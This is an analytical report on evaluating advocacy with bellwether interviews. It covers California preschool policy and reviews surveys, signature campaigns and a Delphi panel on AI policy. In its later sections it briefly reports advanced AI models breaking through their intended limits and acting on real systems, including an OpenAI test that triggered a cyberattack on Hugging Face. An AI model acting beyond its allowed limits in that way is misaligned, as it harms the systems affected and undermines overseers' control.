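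The likely causes of the errors are more relevant to advocacy evaluation than their size. One likely cause is whom insiders hear from. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians mistook the people who contacted them for the public. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. Congressional aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and citizens' groups, were less accurate. In an experiment, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

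The source of the bias matters when an evaluator compares two waves of interviews. A constant bias would cancel out, but one that comes from contact can change with every campaign. Broockman and Skovron found that politicians didn't appear to have the same conservative bias in earlier decades, when Republicans were not contacting them disproportionately. Suppose the smoking campaign generates 2,000 calls to legislators between the two waves, and bellwethers then report that voters now support a ban. The calls may have changed the bellwethers' impression of public opinion without changing public opinion itself.

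Insiders' mistaken belief about what the public wants would still be worth recording, because it can affect votes. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or one poll, changed how legislators voted. The evaluator should report the belief as a change in what insiders think the public wants, and use a poll to measure public opinion itself.

The other likely cause is projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions. Aides whose views differed from those of their constituents made larger errors. Bellwethers may likewise overestimate how many legislators agree with them. Warning them might not help much. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found that encouraging officials to avoid projection made them less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but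 no better at identifying the majority's opinion. A simpler precaution is to record each respondent's own position, as the bellwether script already does, and report supporters' and opponents' estimates separately.

### Forecasts of what will pass

The psychologist Philip Tetlock described the best-known test of political forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little or no better than someone who gave every possible outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

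Most of Tetlock's questions were about matters such as elections, wars and economic growth, rather than whether a legislature would pass a particular bill. A statehouse lobbyist whose job includes counting votes could well do better than Tetlock's experts when predicting next week's vote. But bellwethers have to forecast five years ahead, when the state may have different legislators and a different governor.

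Insiders can also be good at telling likely policies from unlikely ones but too optimistic about all of them. Suppose three forecasters each give probabilities for 20 bills, of which two pass. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Probability for each of the 2 bills that pass | Probability for each of the 18 that fail | Average squared error |
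|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that about 1 bill in 10 passes | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Knows the bills | 60% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Knows the bills but is too optimistic | 80% | 40% | 0.15 |

The third forecaster gave both successful bills a higher chance than any of the failures, but still scored worse than the first, who knew nothing about the individual bills. If bellwethers resemble the third forecaster, an evaluator could trust their judgment that a smoking ban is more likely to pass than rent control, but not their estimate that either has an 80 percent chance.

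A single bellwether study can't show whether its respondents are good forecasters. If 40 people forecast whether a state will adopt a ban, there is only one outcome to check their forecasts against. If the state adopts it, those who gave it a 90 percent chance will look accurate, even if they give every proposal 90 percent.

### What happened to preschool in California

In 2005 and 2008, interviewers for the first bellwether study asked bellwethers how likely California was to establish universal preschool within five years. The published accounts don't include the answers, so readers can't compare them with later events to calculate how accurate the bellwethers were.

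In June 2006, Californians voted on Proposition 82, which would have made preschool free for every four-year-old. It would have added a 1.7 percent income tax on individuals earning at least $400,000 and couples earning more than $800,000 (Education Week, 2006). Many insiders supported it, including legislators, law enforcement officials, education organisations and local chambers of commerce (Jacobson, 2009, *On the Cusp in California*). But more than 60 percent of voters rejected it.

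Anyone who said in 2005 that preschool was high on the state's agenda would have been right, since it went to a statewide vote a year later. But the measure failed, which Jacobson attributes largely to objections to the plan itself. Critics argued that much of the money would go to families who could already afford preschool. Existing childcare providers worried about losing their four-year-olds, whose fees helped pay for the more expensive care of babies. A proposed requirement that all preschool teachers have a bachelor's degree was also contentious.

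A policy has to get through several stages after it reaches the agenda, and even good odds at each stage can multiply to poor ones. Suppose a policy has a 90 percent chance of reaching the agenda, then a 70 percent chance that supporters agree on a plan, a 60 percent chance that they find the money and a 50 percent chance of winning the final vote:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19

A bellwether could be right about the first stage and still badly overestimate the chance of adoption by paying too little attention to later stages. Looking at how similar proposals fared in the past can help correct this. After voters rejected Proposition 82, an opinion essay in Education Week (2006) observed that initiatives like it tend to fail, a pattern forecasters could have considered before the vote.

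After the defeat, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration backed a new preschool literacy programme, and in 2008 the legislature merged several overlapping preschool programmes into one. This supports the evaluators' 2009 conclusion that preschool was firmly on the agenda.

In October 2009, when the state faced a shortfall of more than a quarter of its budget, Jacobson judged that a universal system was unlikely in the near future. She was right, but within about a year Schwarzenegger signed the Kindergarten Readiness Act, which created transitional kindergarten, a new grade for some four-year-olds that eventually became universal. The first classes began in 2012, and advocates had to fight off cuts that the next governor, Jerry Brown, proposed, according to the Packard Foundation's *Children, Families, and Communities Program* (2024).

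Even after the 2021 expansion law, only about 42 percent of four-year-olds were eligible for transitional kindergarten in 2022–23, according to PPIC's *Assessing Transitional Kindergarten's Impact on Elementary School Trajectories*. The Learning Policy Institute's *Universal Preschool in California* (2026) gives 2025–26 as the first school year in which all four-year-olds were eligible.

Whether a forecast from 2005 or 2008 came true depends on what counts as adoption.

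| What counts as adoption | When it happened | Within five years of the 2005 interviews? | Within five years of the 2008 interviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law creating a new public school year for some four-year-olds, whatever their family's income | 2010 | Close to the deadline | Yes |
| A law extending it to all four-year-olds | 2021 | No | No |
| All four-year-olds eligible | 2025–26 | No | No |
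| Preschool for all three- and four-year-olds, the programme's original goal | Not by 2025–26, when three-year-olds still had to qualify by income | No | No |

Bellwethers who expected a modest first step and those who expected nothing universal could both claim to have been right. An evaluator who wants to check forecasts later should therefore specify a precise outcome, such as "the governor signs a law that makes every four-year-old eligible", and ask for its probability as a percentage.

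Eligibility also differs from enrolment. The Packard Foundation expected the programme to serve up to 400,000 children in 2026. NIEER (2026), a research institute that tracks state preschool, counted 278,273 children in California's two state programmes in 2024–25, 25,447 more than the year before. Another increase of that size would bring the total to about 304,000.

The vote on Proposition 82 also complicates the evidence on insiders' perceptions of the public. In 2016, 67 percent of likely voters told the research institute PPIC that the state should fund preschool for all four-year-olds. The ballot measure came ten years earlier and, unlike the poll question, involved a specific tax and an opposition campaign. Politicians who underestimate a policy's support in polls may be better at judging how people would vote on an actual proposal. The surveys of politicians and aides didn't test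 this.

### Which answers deserve most weight

Recent, specific reports of what legislators did, from people who were in a position to see it, deserve the most weight. General impressions of the agenda come next, especially when people with different interests share them. If both the restaurant lobby and the health charities say that smoking has become a priority, bias towards one side is unlikely to explain their agreement.

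Forecasts deserve much less weight as predictions, but they are useful evidence of expectations. If the restaurant lobby comes to believe that a ban is inevitable, it may stop trying to defeat the bill and start negotiating exemptions. An evaluator can report that belief as a change in the politics of the issue without endorsing the prediction. The reasons for a forecast are often more useful than the forecast itself. If a bellwether in 2005 had said that universal preschool was unlikely because voters would object to paying for wealthy families, the campaign would have had a specific objection to address.

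### Testing the bellwether method directly

Harvard Family Research Project introduced bellwethers in 2007 as people whose opinions have "predictive value", and Coffman and Reed repeated the phrase in their brief. Neither reports testing this claim. The California evaluators' conclusion about the agenda has held up well, but it is only one case, and they also drew on evidence other than the interviews.

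A direct test would check whether bellwethers' answers predict what legislators do next, and whether they do so better than cheaper sources. Here is a miniature version with invented figures for five issues:

| Issue | Bellwethers naming it (of 40) | Hearings this session | Hearings next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | 27 | 31 | 29 |
| Hospital costs | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Restaurant smoking | 14 | 3 | 14 |
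| Rental housing | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Water rights | 9 | 7 | 6 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of issues

The bellwethers' order differs from that of next session's hearings only in that hospital costs and smoking swap places, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The correlation between this session's hearings and next session's is only 0.3, mainly because smoking rises from last place to second. In this example, the bellwethers knew something that wasn't yet in the public record.

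Five issues are far too few, since a random ordering would reach 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries. A real study might follow 40 issues in each of several states. The researchers would need to fix the list of issues and the counting rules before the first interview, and keep the results private until the next session ended so that advocates couldn't act on them. They should also repeat the interviews to see whether changes in mentions predict changes in hearings, because the research on European parties showed that expert judgements can be accurate about positions at a given time but nearly useless for detecting changes in them.

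The same study could test the method's other assumptions at little extra cost. The researchers could compare connected bellwethers with unconnected ones, and collect percentage forecasts for all 40 issues, which would give each respondent a track record. They should also count newspaper stories about each issue. If that count predicts the next session's hearings as well as the bellwethers do, evaluators could use newspapers to track salience and save the interviews for questions about framing and private negotiations.

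## What studies of AI policymakers have measured so far

Nobody appears to have published a bellwether study of AI policy. Researchers and campaigners have instead surveyed national security specialists, scored politicians' public statements, counted signatures and run a Delphi panel on AI risks. The results mostly show what people think about AI once someone has raised it. They provide much less evidence of where AI ranks among policymakers' priorities.

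These studies often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human abilities in all domains, and superintelligence, which means AI that greatly surpasses them.

### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a partner in the project, supported the survey. It has a stake in the results because it published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says the paper's authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

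IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 for completing a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. Responses arrived between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them through interviews. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median of 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035 |
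| When will superintelligence follow? | Median of 2038, though 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median of 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39% were confident and 39% sceptical |

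Some of these results are easy to misreport. The web summary of the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave for this outcome. A respondent who gave that probability thought AI would probably stay under control.

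Only 56 people gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Of these, 61 percent, or about 34 people, rated the risk at or above their acceptable level. IST also highlights this result as 61 percent of respondents, and in the foreword its chief executive and a retired general call it a majority of respondents, but 34 people is less than a third of the sample. For 16 percent of the 56, the estimate and the limit fell in the same range, so the estimate may have been slightly below the limit.

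The survey can't show how high AI ranks on the national security agenda, because respondents answered more than 70 questions that were openly about AI. When they ranked the top three threats, they were choosing only among threats from AI. The 72 percent who chose adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, might still consider a war over Taiwan a greater threat than any from AI.

The sample causes a similar problem. More than 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, so at most about eight of the 111 could count as unconnected bellwethers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have over-represented people who think AI is an important issue.

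The survey most resembles one round of a Delphi panel, since experts gave estimates and reasons but didn't see each other's answers. Its open questions also provide evidence about how experts frame AI, like the later part of a bellwether interview. Some respondents complained that the national security community treats AI as a tool to acquire, rather than as something that is changing the conditions in which countries deter each other and make decisions. An evaluator could code for both descriptions in later interviews.

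The survey could also serve as a baseline. In July and August 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that advanced models had broken through their intended limits and acted on real systems. The earliest disclosure that IST cites came on 21 July, six days after the survey closed. If IST repeats the questions, it could find out whether practitioners have become more worried, but it would need a different opening question to learn whether AI has become a higher priority.

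### Scoring Congress from public statements

In January 2026, an analyst published scores that language models, not human raters, had given to members of the US Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o scored the member on three scales: how seriously they take AGI, how concerned they are about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focus on competition with China. The analyst paid for the work, which cost a few hundred dollars.

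On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or consider it relevant, 50 meant that China was one of several motives for their position on AI, and 100 meant that it was the only motive. The analyst rated roughly 20 members as taking AGI seriously and found no obvious party divide among them. The members most concerned about the threat to humanity were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to focus exclusively on China.

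This is a version of policymaker ratings, but its scales measure awareness and framing instead of support and influence. They capture differences that a support score would miss. About a third of the members who took AGI seriously talked about it only or mainly as a race with China. A campaign for international limits on AI would need a different argument for these members than for those who fear human extinction.

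The analyst called the exercise subjective and noisy, warned that politicians' positions change constantly, and said an AI model wrote much of the code. Checks of many quotations found very few errors, and the scores the analyst spot-checked seemed reasonable. These checks offer some reassurance about the quotations but much less about the scores, because nobody compared the scores with independent ratings by people who know Congress.

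The model found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the analyst left them out of the charts. Leaving them out affects any average. If the other 384 members had a mean score of 30 for taking AGI seriously and the silent members all deserved a 0, the mean for Congress would be about 22. But members who are silent in public aren't necessarily indifferent. They might be negotiating a bill on AI, or no reporter may have asked them about it.

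The opposite error is also possible, because members can speak dramatically about AI without spending any time on it. Salience depends on what a member's office works on, and public statements only show what the member is willing to say to a particular audience.

The scores could mislead a campaign. For example, the analyst classified Senator Elissa Slotkin as taking AGI seriously but mostly worrying about losing a race with China. Two months later, in March 2026, Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list among the bills that would restrict military uses of AI. The classification may have been fair, because the bill concerns the military rather than threats to all of humanity. But a campaign that relied on the classification to find supporters of limits on AI could have overlooked her.

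The scores also can't show change over time, because they combine statements from different years. One member made the list because of a podcast appearance in 2023. Repeating the exercise would take little work, but a newer model might find more quotations or score them differently, and either difference could be mistaken for a change in Congress.

### ControlAI's briefings and signatures

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers individually and asks them to support a public statement. In a post that also invites donations, Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, reported that by March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and staff in more than 90 US congressional offices. The post also reported that more than 110 UK lawmakers had supported the campaign, and that about half of those it briefed went on to do so.

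Such figures are difficult to add up across countries. ControlAI says on its US page that it has briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff, but a separate count gives 18 members. Research on congressional aides suggests that staff can be very influential, but briefing an aide isn't the same as briefing a senator. In Canada, one MP signed ControlAI's statement on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, which an evaluator could count as one signature or as a whole parliamentary party.

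In early 2026, a ControlAI adviser wrote an account of the more than 140 briefings they had given. Before the campaign, several MPs and parliamentary staff predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers did. This is a small example of insiders wrongly predicting what their own colleagues would do.

The adviser had also expected meetings to differ by party, but they differed more by the lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems. Parliamentarians were surprised to learn that engineers don't deliberately program AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. One interrupted to ask what a single lawmaker could do about such a large problem, and the adviser now brings up practical steps earlier.

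These observations resemble what an evaluator would hope to get from an intense-period debrief. They show which arguments were new to lawmakers and which left them feeling powerless. But they are one advocate's recollections, without a dated sequence of events or accounts from the lawmakers. An advocate also learns less from people who decline a meeting.

### Was the campaign unusually fast?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's UK campaign with eight others. They chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns that varied in method, size and subject, and compiled figures on recruitment, staffing and the advantages each had at launch.

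One study counted 125 ControlAI signatories in the 16 months to 5 May 2026, or about 94 a year. Roughly three staff worked on UK lawmakers, so that is about 31 a year per staff member. The study concluded that the campaign was among the fastest and most efficient of those it compared, and that funding more of this work was likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

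The assessment isn't independent, as its authors acknowledge. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors published the assessment to invite criticism, but nobody had commented on the post by June 2026.

The conclusion about speed depends on which legislators the authors count and what start date they use. Their total for ControlAI includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, while their figure for the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, includes only MPs. They also date ControlAI's outreach from December 2024, but according to the adviser's account, briefings began in September. The table shows rates recalculated from the published figures.

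| Campaign and who counts | Signatories | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures, from December 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, all legislatures, from September 2024 | 125 | 20 months | 75 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers, from December 2024 | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| ControlAI, MPs only, from December 2024 | About 47 | 16 months | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, MPs only | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
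| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |

lgonza and the co-author think Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, is probably the closest match to ControlAI in structure. The two campaigns recruited MPs at about the same rate. ControlAI was faster when peers are also counted, but its average covers only its early period, while Zero Hour's covers more than five years. Campaigns may recruit the most receptive lawmakers first, so comparing the first 16 months of each would be fairer.

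The efficiency claim is also weaker than it looks. Zero Hour had an estimated one or two staff working on Parliament, which works out to between 22 and 45 signatories per staff member per year. ControlAI's 31 is in the middle of that range. Some of ControlAI's signatures also came without a briefing. If each of its 160 or so meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, a success rate of 48.5 percent would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from people who signed without a meeting.

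According to the assessment, ControlAI started without any of six advantages that other campaigns had, including celebrity support. But ControlAI's statement begins by citing Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, who had already made their concerns public. Their concerns probably helped persuade lawmakers much as celebrity support would.

The paper acknowledges that signatures are not policy, that some lawmakers might have reached similar views anyway, and that it can't separate the effect of ControlAI's method from ControlAI's skill in using it. Its funding recommendation goes well beyond this evidence. The paper gives staff numbers but no costs, and it doesn't estimate how much a signature reduces the risk of extinction. A more modest conclusion would be that a small team with few political contacts persuaded a surprising number of lawmakers to sign.

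### What a signature shows

A lawmaker's signature is poor evidence of salience, because ControlAI requested the meeting and raised the issue. Andrea says that lawmakers who had never heard of the risks often leave a meeting as supporters. If so, those lawmakers weren't already thinking about superintelligence, and their signatures don't show whether they kept thinking about it after the meeting.

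Signatures are better evidence of agreement, though signers may not agree with everything ControlAI wants. The UK statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. One lawmaker might sign out of fear of extinction and another because they think the government should keep its promises. The statement doesn't mention a ban, so neither would have endorsed one by signing.

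Some lawmakers may also have signed out of courtesy. The adviser recommends accepting a coffee from an MP even when time is short, because it helps build a relationship, and a lawmaker who likes the visitor may find it harder to refuse to sign. However, insiders expected the word "extinction" to put everyone off, which suggests that signing carried some political risk. That risk was presumably greatest for the first few signatories, so their signatures are probably stronger evidence of conviction than the hundredth.

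The success rate also has a selection problem. ControlAI says it contacted all UK lawmakers, and those who agreed to meet were probably more interested than those who ignored the invitation. About half of the lawmakers it briefed signed, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that the signatories make up only about 9 percent of all UK parliamentarians.

Lawmakers' later actions help show whether they signed out of conviction or courtesy. The assessment attributes 20 public statements about extinction risk to ControlAI's briefings, so at most 16 percent of the 125 signatories had made such a statement. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. On the four-point scale for policymaker ratings, a signature alone might earn a 2 for support,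 and co-sponsoring the amendment a 3.

By September 2026, lawmakers in both the UK and the US had introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's statement, because the signatories asked for a ban.

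The government's refusal also shows why counting signatures can mislead if the count ignores how much influence each signatory has. ControlAI focused on backbenchers, while AI companies focused on ministers. Government records compiled by lgonza and the co-author show that ministers met the AI industry at least 530 times between late 2024 and late 2025, and met ControlAI about once. A score weighted by influence would probably have risen much less than the number of signatures.

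### A Delphi panel on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-round Delphi panel with 272 experts from 37 countries. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis. Panellists needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

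The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 panellists came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, which let them express uncertainty. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, and again assuming that they took "pragmatic" ones.

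In the second and third rounds, the survey software filled in panellists' previous answers to save time, which may have discouraged people from changing them. All three rounds were completed by 214 panellists, or 79 percent, a good completion rate for a Delphi panel.

The panel estimated that, without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

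These figures may be less alarming than they sound, because a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. A very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The IST survey's threshold was more than 10 million deaths, so readers can't compare the two sets of probabilities. Saeri and colleagues also note that their panellists are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

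The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. For these ratings, consensus required at least 90 percent to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent to match it exactly. Panellists reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They may really have agreed more about extreme cases, but a scale that stops at 5 also hides differences among panellists who would have given higher ratings.

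Every panellist was asked to choose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most, which is the most relevant question for an evaluator interested in salience. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent and the concentration of power by 23.5 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th on this question but 20th for severity, which suggests that experts can have a risk in mind without considering it especially dangerous.

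This is a true Delphi panel, but it measured experts' opinions about risks, not how much attention policymakers give those risks or how that attention had changed. The three rounds also can't be treated as three survey waves, because panellists reconsidered the same questions after seeing each other's answers. A change between September and November might reflect persuasion within the panel rather than events in the world.

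The Delphi panel and the IST survey are less independent of each other than they look. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the panel as evidence that AI experts share practitioners' concerns about AI's effects on information, but Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's many authors, most of whom contributed as experts. Although one person can't have changed the results much, both teams recruited through professional networks in a fairly small field, so their samples may overlap further.

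### The closest things to a bellwether study

Surveys of MPs come closer to the right respondents, because most MPs don't specialise in AI. Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy and advocacy, has commissioned at least two from the polling company YouGov. In the first, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood its implications. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports the other, in which 67 percent of a representative sample of more than 100 MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

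These samples should reflect Parliament better than a list of people who agreed to meet a campaign. But the questions named AI, so an MP who had not thought about it for months could still express discomfort. The surveys' headline results also come from different questions, so they don't show whether MPs' opinions changed.

In another study, researchers interviewed 15 policy experts about AI ethics. They generally knew about AI governance efforts in their own fields but had limited knowledge of the main frameworks and regulations. Interviews like these can reveal gaps in understanding and how people frame an issue, but they aren't bellwether interviews, because the researchers wanted to hear about AI and chose people who could discuss it.

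None of these studies began by asking well-placed people with no special tie to AI which issues topped the policy agenda. Until someone does, the evidence that AI has risen on the agenda will come mostly from bills, debates and public statements.

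## Designing an evaluation for frontier-AI policy

Bills and public statements suggest that AI is already near the top of Washington's agenda. An issue that almost everyone names cannot rise much further, so an evaluation of a campaign on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has to measure which AI problem insiders have in mind.

### AI's place on the agenda in late 2026

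WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the November congressional elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027. It advises companies facing investigations, so it has a reason to predict a busy year, but other reports also suggest one. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) appeared three days after the vote. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the investigations lawmakers say they will pursue, including some into AI companies, chips and data centres.

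How much AI seems to have mattered to voters depends on what pollsters asked them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who said AI came last, at 1 percent, among the factors driving people's votes. Both figures could be right, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main one. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide most votes, but that the Democrats' victory made strong legislation on frontier AI much more likely.

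President Trump's statements also changed during the autumn. In mid-September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). Two weeks later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In early December he said that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). An official who dismissed the risks in September and acknowledged them in December might have changed their mind, or might only be following the president.

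### Counting problems instead of mentions of AI

Suppose 34 of 40 bellwethers name AI among Washington's top three issues in January. Even if all 40 do so in July, the share will have risen by only 15 percentage points. The extra mentions might also have nothing to do with the campaign, since someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about human extinction would both say "AI".

Asking directly about a problem creates another ceiling effect. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 84 percent of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, while 7 percent disagreed. Insiders may differ from voters, but a question like this leaves little room for a campaign to show progress.

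The evaluator should ask why the government might regulate AI and record which problems people name before the interviewer suggests any. The interviewer can mention AI without spoiling the measure, as long as they don't prompt people with specific problems.

| Problem | What counts | Borderline answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system acts in ways that its developer or user did not intend and may be unable to stop | "AI safety" or "superintelligence" does not count without an explanation |
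| Cyberattack | Someone uses AI to break into computers, or an AI system does so itself | If the system acted without instructions, loss of control counts too |
| Jobs | AI replaces workers or lowers their pay | "The economy" counts only if the respondent mentions work |
| Children's safety | Chatbots or AI-made images harm children | General complaints about social media do not count |
| Data centres | They raise electricity bills or use too much water or land | Complaints about AI companies' wealth go under "other" |
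| China | China overtakes the US or obtains its technology | A Chinese cyberattack counts under both headings |

Respondents can name several problems, so more mentions of one don't require fewer mentions of another. Some events also fit more than one code. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley to OpenAI about a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that was triggered by an OpenAI test. Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue". A coder who had to choose between cyberattack and loss of control would leave out part of his concern.

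Trump's order makes keyword searches unreliable because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, not just superintelligence in the usual sense. The two terms sound the same in a recorded interview, so coders have to read the surrounding passage to tell which one the speaker means.

The interviewer's vocabulary can also seem partisan. Giella reports that Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term. The interviewer's safest choice is whichever term the respondent uses first. If the respondent hasn't mentioned the subject, the interviewer can refer to "the technology behind systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini".

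### Finding people without a stake

Few people decide frontier-AI policy, and many of them know the advocates. Political spending has added to these connections. According to Gage, AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to an organisation that favours binding rules for developers. Two venture capitalists and OpenAI's president helped fund an opposing network, which supports a single federal law that would override state rules.

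The evaluator can use campaign finance records and guides like Gage's to screen possible respondents. One workable rule is to count people as connected if, in the last two years, they or their employer have received money from an AI company or AI advocacy group, or benefited from its election spending. The rule also covers people who have signed a statement on AI, worked on an AI bill or attended one of the campaign's briefings. The evaluator should record each tie separately so that readers can see whether a stricter or looser rule would change the result.

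Unconnected interviewees are easier to find slightly outside AI policy. They might include chiefs of staff to members of the agriculture committees, federal budget reporters, or hospital lobbyists.

The interviewer should have no public record of opinions on AI and, ideally, should not know who the client is. Some knowledge of the subject helps, because an interviewer who has never heard of loss of control won't know when to ask what a respondent means by "safety". A few practice interviews can teach this, as well as how to react neutrally when a respondent mentions extinction.

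Shared funding is hard to avoid. One foundation might pay for the campaign, the evaluator and a think tank whose staff sit on the Delphi panel. The evaluator should publish these links, along with any money from AI companies. At the end of each interview, the evaluator should also tell the respondent who the client's main funders are. The contract should let the evaluator publish an unfavourable result.

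### Secrecy, party loyalty and company staff

Some of the most important decisions are made in private. LaCasse reports that the White House had shared outlines of its voluntary AI security framework with a handful of companies but had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates asked it to release the details, and one group went to court. Officials who worked on such a framework may be unable to discuss it, so the evaluator needs a separate code for "could not discuss" to avoid recording their silence as lack of interest. The interviewer can still ask which kinds of problem take up most of an official's time.

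Party loyalty can lead respondents to raise or avoid a concern. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the AI safety debate in personal terms. A Republican aide might then avoid a concern because the president had mocked it, and a Democratic aide might raise it for the same reason. The interviewer can ask separately which arguments respondents hear and which they find persuasive. The evaluator should also keep the same mix of parties in each wave and report each party's answers separately.

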